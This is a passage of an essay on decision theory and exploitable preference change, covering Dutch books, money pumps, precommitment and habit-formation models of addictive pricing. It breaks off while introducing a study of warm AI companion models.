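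Her test for separating the two is disputed. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that it demands too much for coherence and counts some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherence. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014) proposes a different interpretation, on which the Dutch book for Reflection fails but the right Dutch books made of simultaneous bets succeed. Reflection still has defenders. In *In Defense of Reflection*, Huttegger thinks that Dutch books spread over time support such principles if one reads them undogmatically, and he gives a separate argument based on minimising the expected inaccuracy of one's beliefs. But none of this shows that every guaranteed loss is proof of irrationality, since Persi's friend still seems right to give heads 0.95.

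### Loss as a tax

Isaac Levi argues in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002) that a loss from a series of trades over time cannot prove that the agent is irrational. He contrasts such a series with a Dutch book whose bets are all offered at once. Someone who accepts every bet in a simultaneous book could have refused them all, and would have done better whatever happened. But when the offers come one at a time, the agent can only predict its later choices, so it never has the option of refusing everything. It therefore never picks an option that is worse than another it could have picked. Levi compares its losses to a tax on having certain preferences. Giving up the preferences to avoid the tax is like deciding that grapes out of reach are sour, which may be prudent, but rationality does not demand it.

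Like Davidson and colleagues, Levi still considered cyclic preferences irrational because they leave a person unable to choose rationally from all the options at once. An agent whose preferences change can make that choice. For example, the bicycle owner who values the bicycle at $10 today and $16 tomorrow can choose rationally from any list of options on either day.

Rabinowicz thinks Levi goes too far. He observes that these schemes, including the simultaneous ones, work only on people who decide about each offer separately. Anyone who considered the offers together would see that refusing them all is better than accepting them all. He concludes that the arguments support conditional advice: if you make decisions one at a time, you should satisfy these constraints. To meet Levi's objection, he imagines an agent that could settle the whole series of trades at the start but never thinks of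 doing so. Levi answers that the agent is then irrational for ignoring an available option. Rabinowicz replies that everyone ignores available options in nearly every choice, and that the alternatives a person considers need only cover every possibility, as "accept" and "refuse" do.

Rabinowicz is more persuasive than Levi about how people really decide. But he agrees with Levi that it is unreasonable to avoid the tax no matter what, particularly when the constraint has little appeal of its own. His example of such a constraint is Reflection.

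The same is true of a constraint against changing one's preferences. An agent whose preferences nobody could change would be safe from every pump that relies on persuasion. But it would also never learn to like olives or be won over by a political argument, which is a lot to give up to keep $6. Deciding about all the trades at once would not be enough to protect an agent whose preferences can change. It could resolve on Monday to refuse both swaps, but if the exploiter has changed its preferences by Wednesday, it will have to carry out a decision it no longer likes.

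Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the core requirements of decision theory bind only agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. An agent without that wish may be able to avoid a pump in other ways, such as by temporarily adjusting its preferences. She still thinks that letting oneself be pumped is often irrational, because it frustrates desires more basic than a ranking of whole outcomes. This fits the agent with A and B quite well, because the exploiter never changed the agent's desire for money. The agent therefore has good reason to regret the loss, though this doesn't yet show which of its choices was wrong.

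### Why the trades look foolish

Many people will still feel that an agent who pays to swap two goods and then pays to swap them back has been irrational. Doody begins with such a case, in which someone pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple and another nickel to trade back. He tries to explain why there seem to be norms of rationality across time, without taking a side on whether there are any.

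He compares two game shows. In the first, a contestant can put a $50 voucher in box A, which contains a skiing holiday, or box B, which contains a beach holiday. She slightly prefers the beach and puts the voucher in B. Then she comes to prefer skiing, so she takes box A and loses the voucher. In the second show, the contestant prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise but doesn't know which box holds which. A die roll decided the placement, with a 5/6 chance of the ranch going in box B, so she puts the voucher there. The ranch turns out to be in box A, so she takes that box and loses the voucher.

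Both contestants lost a reasonable bet. By Doody's calculation, it made sense for the first contestant to put the voucher with the beach holiday as long as she thought she was no more than 50% likely to change her mind. Yet she seems foolish, while the second contestant seems only unlucky. Doody attributes this difference to people's standing desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. The first contestant could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach holiday and the voucher, but the second had no way to hide her bad luck. People also value steady preferences in a partner or teammate, because fickle people are hard to predict.

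If Doody is right, the feeling that the banana trader is irrational is weak evidence for a norm across time, since we would have that feeling even if no such norm existed. His account doesn't rule out such a norm, and Briggs's argument about planning doesn't depend on the feeling. Doody also observes that if the first contestant changes her mind because her doctor calls to say that she is allergic to salt water, her behaviour no longer seems irrational. The judgement depends on what caused the change, which matters for induced preference shifts because an exploiter causes them.

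### When the exploiter causes the change

The bookmaker in the football example didn't know whether the woman's credence would fall, so he had to cover both possibilities and made only $1. Suppose instead that he can lower her credence whenever he likes, and she doesn't know this. He can leave out the bet on her credence, sell her the bet on the match for $15, and buy it back for $10 after lowering her credence, earning $5. He can earn more by also reversing the bet on her credence. She considers that bet fair from either side, so he pays her $1 for a promise of $5 if her credence falls, and then makes it fall. Her total loss is then $9.

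Her credences account for $1 of this loss, because a bookmaker who knew no more than she did could have taken that much. The other $8 comes from the exploiter's secret control over an event that she thought had a 1/5 chance. Losing it is no more a sign of irrationality than losing a bet to someone who has fixed the match. Gustafsson requires that the exploiter not rely on knowledge the agent lacks, so the $8 doesn't count as evidence that she is irrational.

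However, an exploiter doesn't always need to know something the agent doesn't. The nobleman knows at twenty what he will want at sixty. A salesman might tell a customer, "You will want the old one back by spring, and I will charge you for it." If the customer believes him, they both know the same things, which satisfies Gustafsson's condition.

If the customer doesn't believe him, whether she is at fault depends on her evidence. If the same salesman has talked her round every spring for three years, her confidence that it won't happen again is badly supported. But this is an ordinary mistake about evidence that she makes at the time of the first trade, so we can criticise it without a norm that applies across time.

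It is hard to judge whether an agent is at fault for being open to influence. In Briggs's example of a change in standards, an agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university where all the professors believe that people may choose what to believe, and he expects that he would probably come out believing in God. Briggs says that what he should think now depends on whether he sees the place as an education, a trap or some mixture of the two. Changes in taste raise the same question. A cyclist who borrows a comfortable bicycle for a month may be glad to discover what she likes, even if the lender profits from it. It is easier to criticise a man who keeps opening a catalogue that he knows always makes him want coats he never wears. But the criticism is of his decision to open the catalogue, which is bad by the preferences he has when he opens it. Someone who is secretly given a drug like LSQ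 by an exploiter has made no such decision and deserves no criticism.

If the agent's preferences were coherent at every trade, they are the least likely place to find irrationality. The exploiter may be morally to blame for the loss, but that doesn't settle whether the agent was rational. A swindler can be to blame whether the victim ignored three clear warnings or had no way of knowing about the swindle.

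The case for calling the agent irrational is strongest when the exploiter changes only what the agent is thinking about. The cyclist buys the fast bicycle when someone mentions Saturday's race and buys back the comfortable one when someone mentions her bad back. If she cares about both speed and comfort throughout, she goes wrong at each trade, ignoring her back on Monday and the race on Wednesday. She violates Doody's minimal requirement, which is to choose what is best given everything one cares about at the time. Even someone who accepts only requirements at a single time can call that irrational. But if the reminders really change how much she cares about each, she is more like the nobleman, and the loss alone doesn't show that she is irrational.

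## What an agent can do when it expects to be changed

Foresight can help the agent with goods A and B, though it didn't help the Russian nobleman. How well it protects an agent depends on how the agent plans and on whether refusing an offer gets rid of the exploiter.

### Three agents and the two-trade pump

In the two-trade pump, each swap costs $3, and the agent values A at $10 and B at $14 until the exploiter reverses the two values. If the agent refuses the first swap, the exploiter has nothing more to offer.

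A naive agent picks the plan that is best by its present valuation. Here it plans to swap A for B and keep B, because B is worth $11 to it after the fee and A is worth $10. The agent may know that the exploiter will come back and change its mind, but it ignores this when it plans, and after the persuasion it swaps B back for A.

A sophisticated agent needs to know that the second offer is coming and that by then it will prefer A by more than the fee. It doesn't need to know how the exploiter will persuade it. It refuses to buy B because it predicts that it would swap back, leaving it with A and $6 less, which is worth $4 today. It doesn't have to be certain that the persuasion will work. If the chance is p, buying B is worth 11 − 7p dollars today, which is less than the $10 that A is worth whenever p is above 1/7.

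A resolute agent buys B and refuses to swap back, whatever it prefers by then. The agent doesn't have to predict its later valuation, because a plan such as "one trade and no more" is enough if the agent can carry it out.

| Agent | Ends with | Worth by the first valuation | Worth by the second valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A, with $6 paid | $4 | $8 |
| Sophisticated | A, with nothing paid | $10 | $14 |
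| Resolute | B, with $3 paid | $11 | $7 |

The resolute agent does best when judged by its earlier preferences and worst when judged by its later ones, so the case for being resolute depends on giving the earlier preferences priority.

In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond described a potential addict who faces the same kind of choice. He would most like to try a drug for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has tried the drug, he will prefer to continue. If he is naive, he tries it intending to stop, but becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he never starts. If he is resolute, he tries it and stops.

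Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, explains why foresight defeats simple pumps. A sophisticated agent knows where the first trade will lead, so it accepts only if it prefers that outcome to what it already has. It therefore can't end up with its original holding minus a payment. He applies this to agents with cyclic preferences, but the reasoning uses only the agent's preferences at the first trade and a correct prediction of what follows. So it also covers an agent whose preferences will change, provided that no more trades are offered if it refuses the first.

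### Paying to leave

Now suppose the agent holds A, which it values at $14, and values B at $10. It is in the exploiter's shop, and it foresees that if it stays, the exploiter will persuade it to pay $3 to swap A for B. Leaving costs $1. By the agent's current values, staying would leave it with $7 (B minus the $3 fee) and leaving would leave it with $13 (A minus $1), so it pays the dollar and leaves. It could have kept both A and the dollar by staying and refusing every trade, but it predicts that it wouldn't refuse.

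The exploiter makes this dollar without changing anyone's preferences or trading any goods. It could have charged up to $7, because the agent would otherwise pay the $3 fee and lose $4 of value by having B instead of A. So the exploiter can earn more than twice the swap fee by threatening persuasion, and it saves the cost of persuading anyone.

The example assumes that the agent must pay a dollar to leave and that the exploiter collects it. If leaving were free, the agent would leave with A and lose nothing, and if the dollar went toward bus fare, the exploiter would gain nothing. The example also assumes that the agent can't protect itself by staying and refusing to listen, and that it believes the threat. The threat is believable if persuasion costs the exploiter less than it earns. As before, the agent leaves if it thinks the chance of being persuaded is above 1/7.

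The example also assumes that the agent decides by its present valuation. Suppose the persuasion would reverse the two values. By the new valuation, B would be worth $11 after the fee and A only $9 after the charge for leaving, so an agent that deferred to its future self would stay.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed a similar pump for agents with cyclic preferences and foresight. In the dean's office example, the candidate holds contract A, and he prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean first invites him to pay a small sum to keep A and end the meeting. If he declines, the dean will offer him B for A, and if he declines that too, C for A. The candidate knows that he would accept C at the end, so he would accept B when the dean offered it. Declining to pay now would therefore leave him with B. He prefers A to B even at a price, so he pays to keep the contract he already has. Gustafsson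 describes an extended version in which the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

The dean's money pump requires three contracts and a candidate with cyclic preferences. The shopkeeper's pump relies on expected persuasion instead of a cycle, so it requires only two goods and can work even if the agent's preferences are coherent at every moment.

### An exploiter who comes back

Rabinowicz's own pump from 2000 relies on an exploiter who repeats every refused offer, and it has no charge for leaving. Suppose the dean will see the candidate three times. As in the original story, he offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at $20 each. But if the candidate refuses an offer, the dean repeats it at the next visit.

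On the last visit, the candidate will accept whatever the dean offers, because he prefers it to what he has and no more offers will follow. Knowing this, he will also accept on the second visit, so he will trade on both later visits whatever he does on the first. If he accepts the first offer, he will end up with A and $60 less after three trades, rather than B and $40 less after two. He prefers A to B even at the higher price, so he accepts, although he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

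For the pump to work, the candidate must know how many visits there will be and that the dean will repeat refused offers. He must also use backward induction and trust himself to choose rationally on every later visit. The payments must be too small to reverse his preferences. Rabinowicz proves that under these conditions the pump works for a cycle of any length and any number of rounds.

An exploiter couldn't make the two-trade pump work just by repeating its offer. If the agent refuses to buy B today and the exploiter makes a last offer of B tomorrow, the agent can buy it then and stop. If the exploiter persuades the agent to value A more in the meantime, the agent will be happier with what it has. A persistent exploiter is dangerous to an agent with coherent preferences only if it can still make a bad trade attractive tomorrow after the agent refuses today.

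Rabinowicz gives an example of this, using the same bets as in the football case. Suppose the woman knows on Monday that by Friday somebody may have brainwashed her into doubting her team. If that happens, she will sell the bookmaker her Friday promise for $10. By her Monday credence the promise costs her $15 on average, so she expects to lose $5. She would refuse Monday's bets if that made the bookmaker go away, but he will come back on Friday whatever she does, and she knows she will accept his offer. Taking Monday's bets therefore can't make things worse, and he adds a few cents to each to make them attractive, so she takes every bet, knowing that together they guarantee a loss.

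Levi assumed the bookmaker would give up after a refusal. Rabinowicz notes that the philosopher Brian Skyrms had already answered this in 1993, concluding that "Seeing it coming does not help." Like Hedden, Rabinowicz doesn't think the loss proves the person is irrational.

### Binding oneself

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. Strotz (1955) quotes this passage at the start of *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, an early economic analysis of people who expect to abandon their own plans.

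Strotz imagines someone who has a fixed amount to spend over a period and plans at date τ to maximise

∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

Here C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the utility it gives at that time, and λ is a weight that depends on how far ahead t is. He shows that if this person keeps reconsidering, they will follow their original plan only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means they discount the future at a constant rate.

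Suppose someone gives this year's pleasures a weight of 1, next year's 0.5 and the following year's 0.4. In 1956, they treat 1957 as 1.25 times as important as 1958 and divide their savings accordingly. When 1957 arrives, they treat it as twice as important as 1958, so they spend some of the money they had set aside for 1958. If the weights were 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the ratio would be two to one in both years, and they would keep to the plan. Economists call such reversals dynamic inconsistency, and Shefrin (2025) gives the example of a person who keeps putting things off until tomorrow.

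Strotz describes two remedies. The sophisticated agent uses the first, consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those it will actually follow. The second is precommitment, which means removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz observes that people even pay for precommitment. They join Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, and he took his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

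Paying to leave the shop is a precommitment too, and Strotz sees nothing irrational in paying for one. But his savers pay to protect themselves from their own impatience, which nobody caused. The shopkeeper creates the danger and then charges for the escape, which is closer to demanding protection money. (Spending limits and cooling-off rights can help protect customers without such a payment.)

Strotz also argues that people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have. This uncertainty, he says, also leads them to pay to keep their options open. For example, an agent that locks A away until the exploiter has gone can't swap A if it learns in the meantime that A is about to break.

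An agent that binds itself also sides with its earlier preferences over its later ones. When Ulysses begs for release, his crew have to decide whether to follow his earlier order or his new one. Strotz thinks the idea of respecting a consumer's own choices has no clear meaning here, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals."

Some changes of taste need no remedy. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) give conditions under which the naive and sophisticated plans are the same for a consumer of a single good. Such a consumer behaves as if their tastes never changed, which reduces the risk of a Dutch book.

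### Doubts about backward induction

McClennen (2009), in *Exploitable Preference Changes*, rejects the reasoning that leads the sophisticated agent to pay. He argues that money pumps assume the agent uses backward induction, and that the conclusions of backward induction are irrelevant in such cases. If he is right, an agent can give up axioms such as Independence, or the axiom that adding or removing other options shouldn't change how an agent chooses between two, without any practical disadvantage. Despite its title, the paper defends agents who violate these axioms, whereas the agent in the shop has coherent preferences and expects somebody to change them.

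A common objection to backward induction is that it assumes an agent would still choose rationally after making an irrational choice. In the pump with repeated offers, the candidate has to consider what he would do after refusing the first offer, even though refusing would be irrational by his own reasoning. It isn't obvious why he should expect to choose well after that.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this problem in the pump where the candidate pays to end the meeting. Every choice that backward induction recommends in that pump ends the series, so the candidate never has to trust himself after a mistake. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) present a pump that also doesn't require this trust, against people who dislike ambiguity (uncertainty with unknown probabilities).

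The objection has little force against the pay-to-leave example. There, too, paying ends the matter, and the agent has to predict only one later choice. It only needs to expect that it will act on its preferences at that time. Rabinowicz similarly argues that the brainwashed bettor can use backward induction as long as she expects to act sensibly on her mistaken beliefs. But McClennen's broader challenge remains, because he thinks a rational agent could resolve to stay and refuse.

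### Whether resolve can survive persuasion

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments. In the simplest version, the agent acts against its preferences. He considers this irrational because an agent's preferences should already include everything it cares about. In another version, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. He replies that people can obviously still break their plans. Tying oneself to a mast does remove an option, but the original problem didn't include that choice.

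The agent might instead revise its preferences to fit the plan. Gustafsson takes the need to revise them as a sign that they were irrational, as he does in his reply to Anand, Hansson and Nozick. Two other versions give the agent a preference for keeping its plans, either as a second-order preference (a preference about its preferences) or as an ordinary one. He answers that any such preference belongs among the ordinary ones, and that having made a plan is no reason to care about it now. In the last version, the agent keeps its plan only when it doesn't prefer to depart from it, which doesn't help an agent that does prefer to depart.

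Some of these objections are weaker when an exploiter is going to change the agent's preferences. If the agent in the shop resolves to keep A, it is trying to hold on to its original preference, not admitting that the preference was faulty. Gustafsson also argues against caring about a plan for its own sake, because the agent already preferred the choice that the plan rules out when it adopted the plan. This is true of the dean's candidate, who preferred C to A all along, but not of the agent in the shop, who wants its later self to keep A.

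But his objection to acting against one's preferences still applies. Once the exploiter has persuaded the agent, the agent prefers B, all things considered. If it no longer cares about its plan, it has no reason of its own to refuse.

According to Rabinowicz, McClennen held in 1990 that adopting a plan changes what the agent later considers worth choosing. On this view, a resolute agent protects itself by influencing its own later preferences, which the exploiter is trying to push in the opposite direction.

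To see what this could achieve, suppose that keeping its plan is worth s dollars to the agent. After the persuasion, it will pay a fee f for B only if

v₂(B) − v₂(A) > f + s

where v₂ is its new valuation of each good. If it has come to value B at $4 more than A and the fee is $3, then s = $2 is enough to prevent the sale. The exploiter can respond by raising the difference above $5, or by reducing s below $1. A salesman might do the latter by saying that the agent made its plan before it knew much about B, or that sensible people don't let yesterday's decisions rule them. Gustafsson's arguments against resolute choice would be useful to him.

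The agent could also resolve not to reconsider its plan, but the exploiter may be able to change that resolution too. Such resolutions can still be worthwhile, because they make persuasion more expensive and may make it unprofitable. They can't guarantee safety against an exploiter who can cheaply change any of the agent's attitudes.

Rabinowicz regards resolve as an ability that varies between people. It tends to be stronger over short periods and can improve with practice. He thinks it is good to have but not required for rationality. He recommends "wise choice", which means considering only the plans one expects to carry out. If the agent in the shop thinks it has a chance q of keeping its plan to refuse, staying is worth 7 + 7q dollars, and leaving is worth $13. It should therefore stay only if q is above 6/7, or about 86%. It should be careful about basing q on its past record, since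 resisting ordinary temptation is easier than resisting someone who is trying to weaken its resolve.

The ropes held Ulysses whatever he came to want, so he didn't have to rely on his resolve. But he still depended on his crew, and he had put wax in their ears to keep the Sirens from changing their minds too. Similarly, an agent that gives A to a friend for safekeeping is protected only if the exploiter can't persuade the friend.

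## Tastes that change through consumption

Using something often makes people want it more, even without any persuasion from the seller, and a seller who expects this can plan prices around it. Unlike persuasion, which can push a person in any direction, a habit usually strengthens the preference for what the person already has. This helps a seller who wants to raise prices, but it hinders an exploiter who wants the buyer to trade in a circle.

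### The habit stock

Economists model a habit as a stock of past consumption that affects how much a person wants to consume now. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treat this stock as a kind of capital that grows with use and wears away over time. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, divide time into periods and let the stock s follow the rule

s(t + 1) = ρ · [s(t) + x(t)]

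Here x is consumption, and ρ is the share that survives into the next period. If ρ is 1/2, one unit consumed today adds 0.5 to the stock next period and 0.25 the period after. The buyer's utility in one period is

u = (ξ − p) · x + ζ · x · s + φ · s + (η/2) · x²

The price is p, and ξ is what the first unit is worth to someone with no habit. The number η is negative, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The habit enters twice. ζ measures how much it adds to the value of consuming, and φ measures how it affects the buyer whether they consume or not, so φ is negative if the habit brings cravings or damages health. A buyer who thinks only about the present period consumes

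x = (ξ − p + ζs) / (−η)

Past use therefore raises this buyer's demand exactly when ζ is positive.

A buyer who looks ahead also considers what today's use will do to the stock. For this buyer, Becker and Murphy show that past use raises present use if

(σ + 2δ) · α_cs > −α_ss

Here σ is the rate at which the buyer discounts the future, and δ is the rate at which the stock wears away. α_cs measures how much a larger stock adds to the value of consuming one more unit. α_ss is negative and measures how quickly the value of extra stock falls as the stock grows. The condition is known as adjacent complementarity, and people who care little about the future meet it more easily. For someone who ignores the future, σ is infinite and any positive α_cs is enough.

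If the effect is strong, the stock can have a critical level below which use dwindles to nothing and above which it keeps growing, at least for a while. Becker and Murphy think this explains why few people consume small amounts of highly addictive goods such as cigarettes. It also suggests that a seller can stop giving someone free samples once the samples have pushed that person past the critical level.

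Becker and Murphy argue that addicts have stable preferences, because the utility function never changes and only the stock does. The woman with two shirts can similarly be described as having fixed preferences over whole histories. But the price the buyer would pay for the next unit still changes, and a seller can profit from that change if the buyer doesn't foresee it.

### A cheap first month

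Suppose a company spends $12 on each month's supply of coffee it delivers. A woman with no coffee habit would pay at most $10 for a month's supply, so the company can't profit from her yet. Her habit follows the rule above with ρ = 1/2, and each unit of stock adds $20 to the most she would pay. The company charges her $5 for the first month and $18 for every month after.

Suppose also that the habit doesn't make coffee more enjoyable and only makes it worse to go without. A month with coffee is always worth $10 to her, while a month without it costs her $20 per unit of stock in headaches and bad temper. (In the formula, ξ = 10, ζ = 20 and φ = −20. The x² term drops out because she takes either one supply or none.)

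| Month | Habit stock | Most she would pay | Price | Her gain or loss | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10 | $5 | +$5 | −$7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | $20 | $18 | −$8 | +$6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | $25 | $18 | −$8 | +$6 |
| 4 | 0.875 | $27.50 | $18 | −$8 | +$6 |
| Total | | | | −$19 | +$11 |

After four months, she is $19 worse off than if she had never started. Yet each purchase made sense if she considered only that month. In the second month, buying coffee left her $8 worse off, but going without would have been as bad as losing $10. This is one-way extraction, because she ends with a habit she didn't have before.

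The same purchases could also have been good for her. Suppose the habit makes coffee taste better and going without it does her no harm, so that φ is zero. She would pay the same amounts each month, and the company's sales records would be identical, but she would gain $23.50 over the four months.

### The buyer's mistake

A buyer who foresaw the cravings would refuse the first delivery. Even if she cancelled after one month, the next three months without coffee would cost her $10, $5 and $2.50. That is $17.50 in all, and she would have gained only $5.

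The scheme makes money because of projection bias. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) defines this mistake as exaggerating how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's current ones. The paper shows that the bias leads people with habits to consume too much early in life, and then to consume more and save less than they had planned.

A person can have this bias to different degrees. Suppose the woman gives weight w to her future tastes and 1 − w to the tastes she has today. Today she has no cravings, so she counts only a share w of the $17.50. She accepts the first delivery if 17.50w is less than 5, which means w is below about 29%. Knowing the later prices doesn't protect her, because she plans to cancel when the price goes up.

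The same bias discourages her from cancelling. In the second month, going without coffee would cost her $10. If she assumes her cravings will stay the same, three months without coffee look like a loss of $30, while three more deliveries at $18 each look like a loss of $24. She keeps buying, although her cravings would fade and quitting would cost her only $17.50.

Smokers seem to look ahead at least a little. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, estimate that a 10% price rise lasting one period reduces smoking by 3% in that period, 1.5% in the next, and about 0.7% in the period before. A habit would produce the fall in the next period, while the fall beforehand suggests that smokers prepare for the higher price. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* shows that earlier results of this kind are very fragile, but it also reports strong evidence that people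 smoke less once a state has announced a tax rise, before the rise takes effect.

If discounts work like price rises in reverse, a 10% discount for all smokers would not pay for itself at these rates, because the seller would give up 10% of one period's revenue to gain less than 10% in extra sales. An introductory price therefore makes more sense when the seller can limit it to new customers, as the coffee company does.

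### Why habits don't lead in a circle

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studied whether people whose tastes keep changing could go from one improvement to the next and end up where they began. His answer in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) depends on whether their preferences are adaptive. Preferences are adaptive if anyone who has consumed a basket of goods x long enough for their tastes to settle, but prefers basket y, would still prefer y to x after getting used to y. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after getting used to living there. Someone whose tastes never change also fits the definition.

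An improvement sequence is a series of baskets of goods in which a person always prefers the next basket to the current one, based on the tastes the current one has given them. If such a sequence could return the person to the first basket with less money, an exploiter could use it as a money pump.

With only two baskets, adaptive preferences rule out a circle by definition, because someone who prefers B while used to A won't want to swap back once they are used to B. With three baskets, the definition isn't enough. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample, which works like this if the baskets are cities:

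| Used to living in | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Paris | Berlin | Rome |
| Paris | Rome | Paris | Berlin |
| Rome | Berlin | Rome | Paris |

This person has a coherent ranking in every city and never regrets leaving the previous one, so their preferences are adaptive. But a removal firm could charge them for each move from Berlin to Paris, then to Rome, then back to Berlin.

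Von Weizsäcker's first theorem gives conditions under which adaptive preferences rule out circles. Preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a basket or in a person's tastes never reverses a strict preference. They must also be non-satiated, meaning more of everything is always better.

The third condition is regularity. For two goods, consider the curve through all the baskets a person finds exactly as good as x. The curves for any two tastes must either be identical or meet only at x. With more than two goods, he adds that if a person can improve from x to y and then to z, some mixture of x and z would also work as the middle step. The three cities don't satisfy these conditions, since there is nothing in between them.

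The idea of the proof is easiest to see if we assume that utilities can be compared across tastes. Write U(x; y) for the utility of basket x to someone who is used to y, and suppose that people enjoy any basket most when they are used to it. Then an improvement sequence from x₀ to x₁ to x₂ gives

U(x₀; x₀) < U(x₁; x₀) ≤ U(x₁; x₁) < U(x₂; x₁) ≤ U(x₂; x₂)

Utility rises whenever the person moves to a better basket and doesn't fall while they get used to that basket, so the sequence can't end at the basket where it began. Von Weizsäcker's full proof doesn't compare utilities across tastes. He proves the theorem for two goods and then shows that any longer sequence with more goods can be moved, one basket at a time, into the plane that contains its first and last baskets, where the two-good result applies.

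His second theorem goes in the other direction and assumes that no improvement sequence forms a circle. It also assumes that preferences are continuous and non-satiated, and that a person with a fixed budget always settles on the same basket, whatever their initial tastes. Under these assumptions, there is a fixed function V such that an improvement sequence leads from x to y exactly when V(y) is greater than V(x). Preferences must also be adaptive, because if someone used to x preferred y, and then preferred x once they were used to y, the sequence x, y, x would be a circle.

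Taking money out of a basket can't raise V. So if a person's tastes meet the conditions, no series of improvements can leave them with the basket they started with minus some money.

V also describes what the person buys in the long run. In one of von Weizsäcker's two-good examples, the relative price of the first good doubles. The person at first reduces the ratio of the first good to the second by about 29%, and the ratio eventually falls to half its original level as new habits form. Someone with fixed tastes and the utility function V would halve the ratio at once.

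Von Weizsäcker wants to use V to judge whether people are becoming better off, so he assumes that they prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, objects that this assumption is implausible for alcohol and tobacco. He also warns that V could be used to justify coercion. If a series of small improvements leads from x to z, V ranks z higher, and a planner might force z on someone who prefers x.

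These objections are strong against V as a measure of welfare, but they don't affect the theorem about circles, which doesn't need the assumption. Vanberg's doubts about the evidence are more relevant here. Von Weizsäcker argues that preferences must be adaptive because human behaviour is fairly predictable. Vanberg replies that other theories could also explain this predictability, and the theorem applies only to people whose preferences are adaptive.

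### What the theorem leaves open

The coffee drinker's preferences are adaptive, but she still lost $19. The theorem didn't rule out this loss because she didn't follow an improvement sequence. Paying $18 for coffee was worse than paying $5, and she accepted it because the company had withdrawn the cheaper offer. But the company can't also charge her for taking the coffee away while she judges by her present cravings.

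Adaptive preferences also mean that a pump based on persuasion needs a larger shift in the agent's preferences. In the pump with goods A and B, a shift of $8 was enough to sell A back for $3. But if using B for a month raises its lead over A from $4 to $6, the exploiter needs a shift of more than $9 to make the same sale.

People can trade in a circle if their tastes shift away from whatever they have. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) calls such preferences "anti-adaptive". Someone who always comes to prefer the flat they don't live in might keep paying an agent to move them between the same two flats. A taste for variety is different because it can be a fixed preference, as it is for the woman with two shirts.

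An exploiter can also create a circle by lending things. Suppose a cyclist owns bicycle A and always values the bicycle she is used to at $14 and the other at $10. The exploiter pays her $1 to ride B for a month, enough to make up for the inconvenience. She gets used to B and pays $3 to swap A for it. The exploiter then pays her $1 to ride A for a month, and she pays another $3 to swap back. She now has A again and $4 less. Her tastes always moved towards the bicycle she was using, but she didn't own it, so when each loan ended she was left with the one she now valued less.

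### Three weeks off the phone

Allcott and colleagues tested for habit formation in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day. The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150.

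The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39% of the control group's average. In the three weeks after it ended, recipients still used the apps for 19 minutes less per day, about a third of the original effect. In the following three weeks, they used them for 12 minutes less per day. An introductory discount relies on the same process in the opposite direction.

The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began. Someone who took full account of the habit would have started cutting down right away, to make the later reduction easier. Participants cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day during the wait, 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for such a person. Most of this reduction came in the first half of the wait, although looking ahead should have had the most effect near the end.

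Yet the participants predicted quite accurately how long the bonus's effect would last. They knew about the habit but acted almost as if they didn't. Warning buyers about a habit may therefore not be enough to protect them, since sophisticated choice also requires people to act on their predictions. If the coffee drinker gave her future cravings a weight of only 12%, she would accept the first delivery.

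The experiment suggests another way to make a circle. The researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, and participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks. A company could in principle charge people for an app that forms a habit and then charge them again for help in stopping. Von Weizsäcker's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover people who want to restrain their own later choices.

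Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, which habits make worse, cause 31% of the use they measured. The figure depends on their model, and the participants, who volunteered during the coronavirus pandemic, did not represent American adults as a whole. The experiment doesn't show how far the companies caused the habit on purpose, but a March 2026 court decision, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms (Brookings, 2026).

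### Wanting an AI companion more and liking it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied repeated use of AI models built to form a relationship with the user. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and assigned each participant to one at random. The warm versions expressed emotions and showed a personal interest in the user.

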